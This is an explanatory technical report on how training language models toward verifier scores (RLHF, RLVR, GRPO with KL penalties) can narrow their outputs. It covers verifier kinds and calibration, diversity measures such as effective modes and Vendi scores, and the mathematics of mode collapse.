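# Training AI models toward outputs their verifier is confident about, and how this narrows behaviour

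## Verifiers, their confidence, and training on their scores

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on scores. The model writes answers, a verifier scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The verifier can be a program that compares answers with a key, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, a person, or the model being trained. The two best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a model fitted to people's preferences as the verifier, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses a check of correctness. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers now use RLVR to train most open models that reason at length before answering.

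Such training can only reward what the verifier recognises. A model trained this way for long enough may therefore narrow to the verifier-confident region, the set of outputs that the verifier accepts with high confidence, and lose the outputs outside it. Critics allege four harms: the model gives fewer distinct answers, produces less that is new, neglects hard questions, and learns errors that the verifier confidently accepts. How plausible each harm is depends on the kind of verifier, what its "confidence" means, and how its scores change the model.

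### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier is an answer checker, which extracts the final answer from a response, tidies the notation and compares the result with a reference answer. Checkers typically err by rejecting correct answers written in a different form. For example, if the reference answer is 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a checker that compares character strings rejects it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports that on mathematics at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but that on average they accept only 86 to 93% of correct answers.

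For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on prepared inputs and check whether its outputs match the expected ones. Unit tests tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong programs, because a program can pass tests that never trigger its mistake. On MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises, 15.3% of a base model's programs passed the original tests but failed an extended set, although on inspection only about half of these were wrong.

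A proof checker such as Lean checks whether every step follows in a proof written in a formal language. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Goedel-Prover among the systems that take their reward from such a checker. Lean's verdict on the proof is nearly certain, but it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. That statement may not capture the problem somebody meant to pose, and Gupta and Joshi find many such faults in existing benchmarks.

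Many qualities of a response can't be checked against an answer key or a test, so RLHF uses a reward model to score them. People compare responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a language model learns from many such choices to give any response a single score. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, gives the example of a blunt and a warm reply to a user who is panicking about a presentation. If raters mostly prefer warm replies, the reward model learns to score warmth higher. The scores have no natural unit, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out that those from the standard kind of reward model can only be meaningfully compared between responses to the same prompt.

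A judge model is a language model that is instructed to grade answers, without special training on preferences. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and replies "YES" or "NO". The same study uses exact matching, a mathematical equivalence checker and code execution for its other tasks, so a single project can involve four verifiers with different weaknesses. Judges tend to accept answers, including wrong ones. One judge that Gupta and Joshi cite accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

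Finally, a model can grade itself. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of doing this in *Mind the Gap*. In one, the model labels its own response "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the score is the probability it gives to "Correct". In others, the model rates its response from 1 to 10 or compares its responses in a knockout tournament. Other methods score a response on whether it matches the model's own majority answer, or directly from the probabilities of the words the model writes.

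### Three things called confidence

A judge's score estimates quality, and its uncertainty describes how far off that estimate could be. A high score can therefore be uncertain. For example, a judge may be certain that one essay deserves 5 out of 10, while its 9 for another is close to a guess.

A verifier's score and its confidence are linked when it answers a yes-or-no question and the score is the probability of "yes". A score of 0.97 is high and confident, 0.03 is low and equally confident, and 0.5 is the least confident. Training towards high scores therefore also means training towards outputs the verifier is confident about. This does not follow for a reward model whose score is a number that isn't a probability, and estimating that model's uncertainty requires something more, such as several reward models trained separately.

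People also infer confidence from agreement, either between verifiers or between repeated samples from one model. Agreement is evidence of low uncertainty only to the extent that the votes are independent, and often they are not. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items that were each labelled by 100 people. The standard correction for correlated votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18 effective votes. The panel was unanimous on 319 items, but its label differed from the human majority's on 29 of them. It was therefore right on 90.9% of the unanimous items, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

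"Verifier confidence" should refer only to a verifier's low uncertainty about its verdict. The verifier estimates this uncertainty itself, and its estimate can be badly wrong.

### Calibration, and being sure and wrong

A verifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Agnihotri and Kapoor give the example that about 80% of responses that receive a reward of 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts outputs into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share that is correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of outputs. On outputs from a model in training, a judge with a purpose-built readout had an error of 0.074. The same underlying model had an error of 0.141 when read in the ordinary way, from the probabilities of its answer words. The better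 judge was still overconfident on problems that the base model (the model before this training) mostly failed, giving an average probability of 0.28 when 17% of answers were correct.

A verifier can also be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If 60% of all answers are correct, a verifier that gives every answer a score of 0.6 has a calibration error of zero.

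*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes judge models as systematically overconfident, and Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report an extreme case in *VERDI*. When GPT-4.1-mini returned its verdicts in a structured format, it gave them a probability above 0.999 on more than 99% of samples, whether they were right or wrong. Three judges from the Qwen3.5 family tended to give higher probabilities to their wrong verdicts than to their right ones. Models that grade themselves are also poorly calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured calibration errors above 0.3 in every base model it tested on mathematics, and found that RLVR made the overconfidence worse.

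A verifier can be confident and wrong even without a neural network. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited a reference answer checker that compares text first, then numbers, then algebra. Its numerical stage accepts any answer within one part in ten thousand of the key. It therefore passes an answer of 10,001 when the key is 10,000, since the gap is exactly at that limit. Xin found that the checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. Running the checker again, or taking a majority vote of five copies, would give the same wrong verdict.

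### From scores to a changed model

The simplest recipe is to filter and imitate:

1. Take a set of prompts and sample several outputs for each from the current model.
2. Score every output with the verifier.
3. Keep the outputs whose score reaches a threshold and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept outputs, with the same next-word objective as in ordinary training on examples.
5. Repeat from the new model, if desired.

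Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) gives an example with five prompts and four outputs each. The best scores for the five prompts are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the best output per prompt gives every prompt one training example. Keeping the five best outputs overall, which here means keeping every output that scores at least 0.7, gives the third prompt two examples and the fifth none. The selection rule therefore determines which prompts the model trains on, whether or not the scores are right. The discarded outputs aren't used in training, so the model learns to imitate the selected outputs but isn't directly trained to avoid the others.

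Policy-gradient training does push in both directions. In its general form, it raises the probability of each sampled output in proportion to how much better than expected the output scored, and lowers it if the output scored worse. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the version that DeepSeek-R1 made popular for reasoning, takes "expected" from the sample itself:

1. Sample a group of outputs for one prompt, for example eight.
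2. Score each one, giving rewards r₁ to r₈.
3. Compute each output's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
4. Adjust the model so that every word of an output with positive advantage becomes more likely and every word of one with negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how far one update can move.

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct, with reward 1, and six are wrong, with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A popular variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation. Lambert notes that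 the division gives more weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never gets right, but that removing it weakens the signal from the lone success on a hard question.

Both procedures depend only on the verifier's score, not on whether the output is correct. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the base model. They keep a frozen copy of the base model and compare the probabilities the two models give to each output the trained model writes. The average of log(trained probability / base probability) over these outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the models are identical and grows as their probabilities differ more. An output that has gone from a probability of 5% to 50% contributes log 10, about 2.3, each time it appears.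 Training then maximises reward minus β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The best solution to this objective has a known closed form. Lambert reports that without the penalty, a model can drift into repeated text, switches of language or fluent reasoning with absurd answers. Most RLHF systems use the penalty, but many RLVR recipes turn it off, which is risky unless the checker is trustworthy.

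### Measuring what training does to the spread of answers

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. Entropy is easy to track during training, but it is an imprecise measure of narrowing. It falls when a model stops giving wrong answers, which is harmless, and it stays high when a model words a single idea in many ways.

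The other common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a question with probability p on each try, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the benchmark score is the average over questions. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) treats pass@k as the natural measure when a user can draw many samples and needs only one to succeed. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and raising k to, say, 64 brings the measure closer to coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at all.

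The two can move in opposite directions. Take a benchmark of two questions, and suppose that training makes the model much better on question A and worse on question B:

| | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Question B | 5% | 0.5% | 96% | 27% |
| Average | 27.5% | 45.3% | 98% | 64% |

Training raised accuracy on a single try by almost 18 points, but with 64 tries the untrained model is far ahead. The gain on A adds almost nothing to pass@64, because 64 tries at 50% were already almost certain to include a success. B contributed so little to pass@1 before training that the loss on B barely lowers it. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that the chance of failing k times in a row shrinks so fast that, at large k, only the hardest questions still affect the average.

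Real models show the same crossing of curves, in a milder form. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RLVR on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and pass@4 through pass@16 by about 4.8 points, but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve and finds essentially no new ones. This result is weak support for that conclusion, since the fall amounts to one problem in thirty. The crossing also does not always occur. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reproduced it, with pass@32 as the larger budget, when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on worked examples, but found that both pass@1 and pass@32 rose when reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint.

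### Where each alleged harm belongs

A verifier can be sure or unsure that an output is good, whether or not the output is correct, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Verifier sure | Verifier unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | Fewer distinct answers: training settles on some of the good outputs and drops others | Less novelty and neglect of hard questions: good outputs earn too little reward to spread |
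| **Output wrong** | Accepted errors: training reinforces a mistake | No alleged harm: holding back reward is what a verifier should do |

In the top-left cell, the verifier makes no mistakes, so any loss comes from the training procedure, which can favour one correct answer over another that is just as good. A better verifier would not help there. In the bottom-left cell, the problem lies entirely with the verifier, and 10,001 for 10,000 is a small example.

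Because the verifier canndistinguish between the two cells in the right-hand column, lowering the reward whenever it is unsure protects against the errors in the bottom cell but also reduces the reward for correct but unfamiliar work in the top cell.

Hard questions only partly fit the table. They belong under "unsure, right" when the verifier is a model without a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite one such verifier that rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. With an exact checker, training neglects hard questions not because the checker is unsure but because all eight answers in the group are wrong, which makes every advantage zero.

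Answer checkers and unit tests don't report uncertainty, so when they reject a correct answer, the rejection counts as confident. This has the same effect on training as the top-right cell, because good work goes unrewarded. How much novelty is lost depends on what the checkers reject. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected mathematical responses, of which 38.5% were correct. The most common reasons for rejection were language, formatting and notation. This suggests that the checkers mostly rejected unfamiliar presentation, which is a smaller loss than rejecting unfamiliar mathematics.

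## What counts as narrowing

Of the four alleged harms, a drop in the number of distinct answers is the easiest to mismeasure, because a model also loses variety when it stops giving wrong answers, which is harmless. Narrowing therefore means a fall in the effective number of acceptable answers, methods or ideas that a model produces.

### The effective number of modes

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, give an exact definition for problems with a checkable answer. Solutions belong to the same mode if they use the same core strategy, whatever their wording. The count then goes as follows:

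1. Sample many solutions to one problem and keep those whose final answer the checker accepts.
2. Drop any that reach the right answer by invalid reasoning. In the experiments a judge model decides this, and the researchers audit it against human labels.
3. Sort the rest into modes and work out the share of each, q₁, q₂ and so on.
4. Compute N = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), the exponential of the entropy over modes. This is the effective number of modes.

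N is 4 if the solutions divide evenly between four methods, 1 if they all use the same method, and somewhere in between if the split is uneven. Ecologists count species in the same way, using a family of formulas called Hill numbers, which *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends to machine learning.

Correct-solution mode collapse occurs when training concentrates a model's correct solutions on a substantially smaller effective number of modes (N), at the expense of modes that had non-negligible probability before. Yu and colleagues measure this by retention, which is N after training divided by N before. Any fall in N is a contraction, but they set no universal threshold for collapse. A contraction counts as partial collapse only if retention falls below a level the researcher chose beforehand.

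Suppose a problem has four valid methods, and a model also makes six different mistakes on it, each equally often. Here are three things that training might do:

| | Share of outputs using methods 1, 2, 3, 4 | Share with mistakes | Effective number, all outputs | Effective number, correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 60% | 10 | 4 |
| After run A | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0% | 4 | 4 |
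| After run B | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| After run C | 40%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 60% | 5.7 | 1 |

Run A removed the mistakes and kept every method, so it didn't narrow, even though total diversity fell from 10 to 4. Run B also reached perfect accuracy, but its retention was only 30%. Run C didn't improve accuracy and replaced three of the methods with the first. When diversity is measured over all outputs, run C looks better than run A, even though run C lost three methods and run A lost none.

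In this report, narrowing means that a model's outputs become less varied than they were before training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) instead compares models with people. It estimates how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divides the model's rate by the human rate. On three social surveys, three of the four small models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers matched more often than people's. On programming problems, where the measure was the similarity of the code, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. A model can therefore narrow during training and still be more varied than people.

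### What narrowing is not

People can mistake the removal of wrong outputs, as in run A, for narrowing, and they can make the same mistake with a fall in token entropy. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token (a word or piece of a word), and developers usually log its average over everything the model writes. That average includes both right and wrong solutions, and the model tends to be more uncertain when writing wrong ones. When Yu and colleagues compared the two on the same questions, failed solutions had higher entropy in all 12 models, and the difference was statistically clear in 10. If correct solutions average 0.2 and failed ones 0.4, for example, raising accuracy from 40% to 90% lowers the overall average from 0.32 to 0.22, even if the way the model writes each kind doesn't change.

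In the same experiments, a variant of GRPO called GTPO drove token entropy close to zero, but the two models trained with it had only a modest loss of effective modes, retaining 84% and 86%. Those were the lowest figures of the six methods tested, so token entropy may still carry some information about mode loss.

More uniform wording isn't narrowing either. The entropy of a model's correct solutions is the entropy over modes plus the average entropy within a mode. If a model learns to call its unknown x every time and to put the answer in a box, only the entropy within modes falls. Readers may miss the varied wording in an essay, but the model hasn't lost any methods or ideas.

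A model can narrow without losing the ability to produce an output. A language model generally gives every text some probability, so in a real model the zeros in run C would be very small positive numbers. A method with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 6% chance of appearing at least once in 64 samples. For most users the method is effectively lost, but a different prompt may bring it back. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, found that general requests for different answers didn't produce different solution strategies on competition mathematics, but prompts that asked specifically for different strategies produced two or three.

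### Separating removed errors from lost solutions

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argued that the apparent loss of diversity after RLHF and similar training is largely due to quality control and to longer answers that each cover more ground. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested the quality-control explanation. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt and measured diversity across all outputs and across only the correct ones. If training only removed errors, diversity among correct outputs should not drop, so any drop there counts as narrowing.

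In Olmo 3, a family of open models, the part that remained was 83% on instructions with checkable constraints, 57 to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, both sets of programming exercises. So Lake and colleagues were nearly right about one task and mostly wrong about another. The HumanEval figure also depends on the measure, since comparing the programs' structure showed that the trained model's correct solutions were much alike.

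Counting modes only among correct outputs introduces a bias in favour of more accurate models. They have more correct outputs, and the effective number of modes tends to rise with sample size because a larger sample is more likely to include rare modes. Karouzos and colleagues found 1.7 effective modes among the base model's correct answers, which averaged about 8.5 out of 16. The trained models had 1.3 to 1.6 on most tasks, among as many as 15 correct answers. Since the bias favours the trained models, the true gap is probably larger.

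A user who draws a fixed number of samples may care instead about how many different good outputs the batch contains. Suppose that in 32 tries, one model writes 4 valid programs, all different, and another writes 30 valid programs of 10 kinds. The second repeats itself more but gives the user more to choose from. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found this pattern in code. Models trained on preferences produced more distinct valid programs per batch than models that had only learned from examples, but also more duplicates among the valid ones. Those models are narrower by the definition used here, but they are still the better choice for that user.

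### Measures of diversity and what they miss

The oldest measures count the distinct n-grams (short sequences of words) in the outputs or calculate how much the outputs' n-grams overlap. They capture only wording, which can become more varied while the ideas become less varied. When Karouzos and colleagues had Olmo 3 write stories, n-gram diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in a trained one, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

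The second pair of numbers are embedding distances. A separate model turns each output into a vector, with similar meanings close together, and the measure is the average distance over all pairs. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested it against alternatives on three components of diversity: how many groups there are, how evenly the outputs divide between them, and how far apart the groups lie. Several alternatives did better, although the average distance is the most widely used. One weakness is that a single average can't separate the components. The average distance is 0.5 both for outputs divided evenly between two ideas at a distance of 1 and for outputs divided evenly among eight ideas 0.57 apart.

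Wording also affects embeddings. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared six models' feedback on essays with human feedback. The models' comments were 27 to 50% more similar to one another than the human comments were, and the gap widened to 48 to 59% after the researchers masked superficial variation.

The Vendi score, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), estimates an effective number of modes without sorting outputs into them. It puts the pairwise similarities of K outputs in a K × K matrix, divides the matrix by K, and computes exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ) from the eigenvalues λᵢ of the resulting matrix. Identical outputs score 1 and entirely dissimilar ones score K. The score depends heavily on the similarity function. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.75 modes, and two with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.2. An algebraic and a geometric proof of the same theorem share a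 topic and much of their vocabulary, so an embedding may well give them a similarity of 0.9. The score would then be 1.2, although a mathematician would count two methods. The figures of 1.3 to 1.7 for Olmo 3 are Vendi scores, so they are useful for comparing models but are not literal counts of methods.

Counting clusters of outputs, or matching outputs against a list of known solutions, comes closest to the definition. For programs, Shypula and colleagues ran each one on the same inputs and treated programs with identical results as one mode. This method needs no judge, but it suits only open-ended tasks, because two correct programs for a fully specified task behave alike even if one uses quicksort and the other merge sort. For text, a judge model usually sorts the outputs, and the count depends on how fine its categories are, such as whether ordinary and strong induction are treated as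 one method or two.

Judges can tell whether responses differ meaningfully if they know what kind of difference to look for. Jain and colleagues asked people whether the responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. When judges were given a description of what matters for the task, their verdicts correlated with the majority verdict at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for vocabulary. The study left out mathematical problem-solving because its annotators lacked the training, so it doesn't show that judges can tell solution methods apart.

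### Hard cases

A model asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country should give the same answer every time. The question has only one acceptable mode, both before and after training, so narrowing is impossible. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, general requests for variety did harm on such questions, with models giving two different answers on average. A mathematics problem also has one right answer, but there may be several methods of reaching it, so narrowing is possible if researchers count methods as modes. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a mode before they measure narrowing.

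A model that answers every request for a joke with a knock-knock joke has clearly narrowed if it used to tell other good ones, but no checker can determine which jokes are good. The same problem applies to the Olmo 3 stories. The trained models' stories beat the base model's in over 97% of comparisons by a judge, while the effective number of modes fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Some of those 6.9 may have been stories that nobody would want to read, and Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of bad answers from the loss of good ones only for tasks with checkable answers. Whether a model has narrowed on jokes or stories therefore depends on the researcher's standard for quality, and if only one joke meets that standard, always telling it doesn't count as narrowing.

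**A contested political question.** Lake and colleagues asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, yes-or-no questions on controversial topics before and after alignment training. The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", while the trained model presented both sides much more often and more consistently. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) says a model has distributional pluralism if its spread of answers matches that of a population, and Overton pluralism if it sets out the whole range of reasonable responses. Training reduced the spread of Llama 2's answers and brought more views into each one.

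Whether the model narrowed depends on whether we count modes as the stances of whole answers or as the views presented within them. Counting views seems fairer for someone who asks once and wants to understand the dispute, but counting stances matters more if the model is standing in for a population, as in a simulated survey. Answers that give "both sides" can still lose views, as when a question has five serious positions and every answer presents the same two.

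**A model can vary its wording and still narrow to one idea.** Jain and colleagues asked several models for a metaphor involving time, and the models defaulted to comparing time to a river. A hundred differently worded river metaphors count as one mode, so the effective number of modes is 1. If the base model also compared time to a thief or a tailor, the trained model has narrowed, even if its n-gram diversity is high.

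### Why scores of single outputs cannot reveal narrowing

A model's average score is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability times its score. Moving probability between outputs with the same score leaves the average unchanged, so runs A and B both have 100% accuracy even though one model uses four methods and the other barely more than one. The 97% win rate for stories doesn't measure variety either. Each comparison sets one story from the trained model against one from the base model, so a model could win every time by repeating a single excellent story.

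*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes, without giving data, a recommendation system that began showing highly repetitive content while its accuracy measures stayed good. Its operators confirmed the problem only after a week or two, when they audited the diversity of its output. Detecting narrowing requires comparing several outputs for the same prompt.

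## Why maximising a score concentrates probability

A model's average score doesn't depend on how varied its good answers are, so maximising the average does nothing to preserve that variety. Whether training also removes the variety depends on how the answers' scores differ, the KL penalty, and the path training takes.

### Reward without a penalty

If training maximises only the expected score, and one output scores higher than all the others, the optimal model produces that output every time, because giving any probability to another output lowers the expected score. This is true however small the difference in scores is.

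If several outputs share the top score, as when a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, every way of dividing probability among them is equally good. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the objective as flat over this set. Putting all the probability on one top-scoring output therefore always maximises a pure reward objective, but it is necessary only when no other output shares the top score.

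### The optimum with a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximises the expected score R minus β times the divergence from the base model. The best solution is then

π\*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where π_base(y) is the base model's probability of output y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for R(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes β · (log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*)), where π is the model in training. Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. Maximising a penalised reward is thus the same task as matching a target distribution.

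GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine this target by comparing two outputs at a time, so that Z cancels:

log [π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂)] = log [π_base(y₁) / π_base(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β.

The log-ratio of two outputs' probabilities is their log-ratio in the base model plus their difference in score divided by β. If two outputs are equally likely in the base model and their scores differ by 0.1, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one are 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, a common setting, they are about 10⁴³ to 1.

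If the score is a judge's probability of "yes", maximising it concentrates probability on the answers the judge is most confident about. If the judge gives two correct answers scores of 0.97 and 0.87, the gap of 0.1 is large enough at β = 0.001 that the target distribution almost never produces the second. Noise in the judge's scores can cause such a gap even when the two answers are equally good.

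However, a low β can favour a rarer output if it scores higher. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which a common output scores 0.75 and a rarer one scores 1.0, with base log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The two are equally likely in the target distribution when β = 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.13. The higher-scoring output is more likely when β is below that value, and the common one is more likely when β is above it.

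### Equal scores keep the base model's ratios

When two outputs have the same score, the last term of the ratio formula is zero whatever β is, so their odds relative to each other stay the same as in the base model. Suppose the base model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01, and wrong answers with a total probability of 0.64. If correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0 and β is small, the target gives wrong answers almost no probability and divides each correct answer's probability by about 0.36. The three correct answers then have probabilities of about 0.83, 0.14 and 0.03.

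The odds are still 30 to 5 to 1. The effective number of modes among correct answers stays at 1.69, so this optimum adds no narrowing.

As β falls, this target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with every rejected output removed. Of all distributions that contain only accepted outputs, it is the closest to the base model. On the questions used in training, it would solve on the first try everything that the base model could solve at all. If pass@64 falls on those questions, training must have missed this optimum.

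GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless wrote in the abstract of their paper's first version that equal verifiable rewards tend to specify "unimodal target distributions". They informally define a distribution as multimodal if all high-reward samples have a high probability. The target of 0.83, 0.14 and 0.03 doesn't meet that definition because the third answer is rare, but neither does the base model in the example. They object that training never raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one with the same score, so it never corrects concentration that was already there.

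The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version drops "unimodal" and describes targets "whose mass concentrates on a single high-reward region". This is more accurate, but the abstract still says that the objective induces diversity collapse by construction. That claim is right for unequal scores and a low β, but for equal scores it is right only if "collapse" means low diversity rather than a loss of diversity.

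### What narrows a model further in practice

Real training concentrates probability more than this optimum does. GX-Chen and colleagues used the ordinary KL-penalised objective to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs ended with the model producing a single number. In most runs that number was 1, which the base model favoured. The optimum would have kept both numbers at their original odds, so it can't explain the runs that ended with 2.

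One possible reason for extra narrowing is that answers that seem to score equally often don't. Developers may combine correctness with smaller terms for format or length, and reward models give graded scores that rarely tie. At β = 0.001, a length term that lowers the score of one of two correct answers by 0.01 changes their relative odds by a factor of about 22,000. Human raters also prefer typical text, which adds a score gap in favour of what the base model already does.

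Many RLVR recipes omit the KL penalty. Their objective then doesn't depend on how the model divides probability among correct answers, so if training shifts the ratios between those answers away from the base model's, the objective doesn't correct the shift.

Training also works from small samples. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has about an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight. If a developer filters such groups and fine-tunes the model on the accepted outputs, the result matches the filtered model on average, but any single round can miss the rare answer. The next round then samples from a model that is less likely to produce it. Small animal populations lose gene variants by chance in a similar way.

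### Why the likelier correct answer pulls ahead

Policy-gradient training can narrow a model even with unlimited samples and equal scores. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show this for a simplified model that chooses between whole answers. Each answer i has an adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit, and its probability is given by the softmax formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ). With scores rₖ of 1 or 0, the expected score J = Σ pₖrₖ is the probability that the verifier accepts an output. The result follows in four steps:

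1. Raising zᵢ makes answer i more likely and all others less likely. The derivative of pₖ with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if k = i, and −pₖpᵢ otherwise.
2. Adding up these effects, the derivative of J with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ(rᵢ − J).
3. Gradient ascent moves each logit at that rate, which for a correct answer is pᵢ(1 − J).
4. The softmax denominator cancels in a ratio, so log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ. For two correct answers, it changes at the rate (1 − J)(pᵢ − pⱼ).

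The rate is positive whenever answer i is the more likely of the two, because the model samples it more often and training therefore reinforces it more. In the example above, J starts at 0.36, and the log-ratio of the first two answers grows at a rate of 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, even though both score 1.

The equations have an exact solution, because exp(−zᵢ) − exp(−zⱼ) stays constant for any two correct answers. If the wrong outputs all give one wrong answer, training without a KL penalty takes the example through these stages:

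| Acceptance probability J | Shares among correct answers | Effective number of modes |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (base model) | 83.3%, 13.9%, 2.8% | 1.69 |
| 90% | 94.6%, 4.6%, 0.8% | 1.26 |
| 99% | 98.3%, 1.5%, 0.3% | 1.10 |
| 99.9% | 99.4%, 0.5%, 0.1% | 1.04 |

The filtered model would have kept the shares in the first row. If the groups are large, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes only how fast the model passes through these stages, because it scales every update on a question by the same factor.

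For equal 0/1 scores, the simplified model collapses in the limit, consistent with Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable. The odds grow more slowly than the exponential rate they give, because the factor 1 − J slows the drift as accuracy rises. The choice of optimiser and regularisation also matter, although they conclude that neither these nor exploration do. The natural policy gradient cancels the factor pᵢ in step 3, so the ratio between equally scored answers stays fixed. A KL penalty makes the base model's ratios part of the optimum, although a weak penalty may restore them only slowly.

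Their demonstration uses a grid in which 35 paths lead to outcome A and 7 lead to outcome B, and the two outcomes earn equal rewards. A policy that picked paths at random would reach A five times as often as B. Early in GRPO training, the policy reached both outcomes, but by the end nearly 100% of its samples reached A, even with an entropy bonus.

### When a model cannot represent the optimum

Sinha and colleagues attribute the problem to the expected-reward objective. Dymetman argues instead that the KL-penalised objective has a good target, but that a real model may be unable to represent it. A language model writes one token at a time. It can easily memorise one accepted output, but to reproduce the exact mix of all accepted outputs it must coordinate its choices across the whole text.

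With a small β, the objective favours acceptance over resemblance. Dymetman compares two distributions over five outputs. The verifier accepts 93% of outputs from the first, and moving 7% of its probability would make it match the filtered model. The verifier accepts 98% of outputs from the second, but 54% of its probability would have to move. When β is small enough, the objective ranks the second higher.

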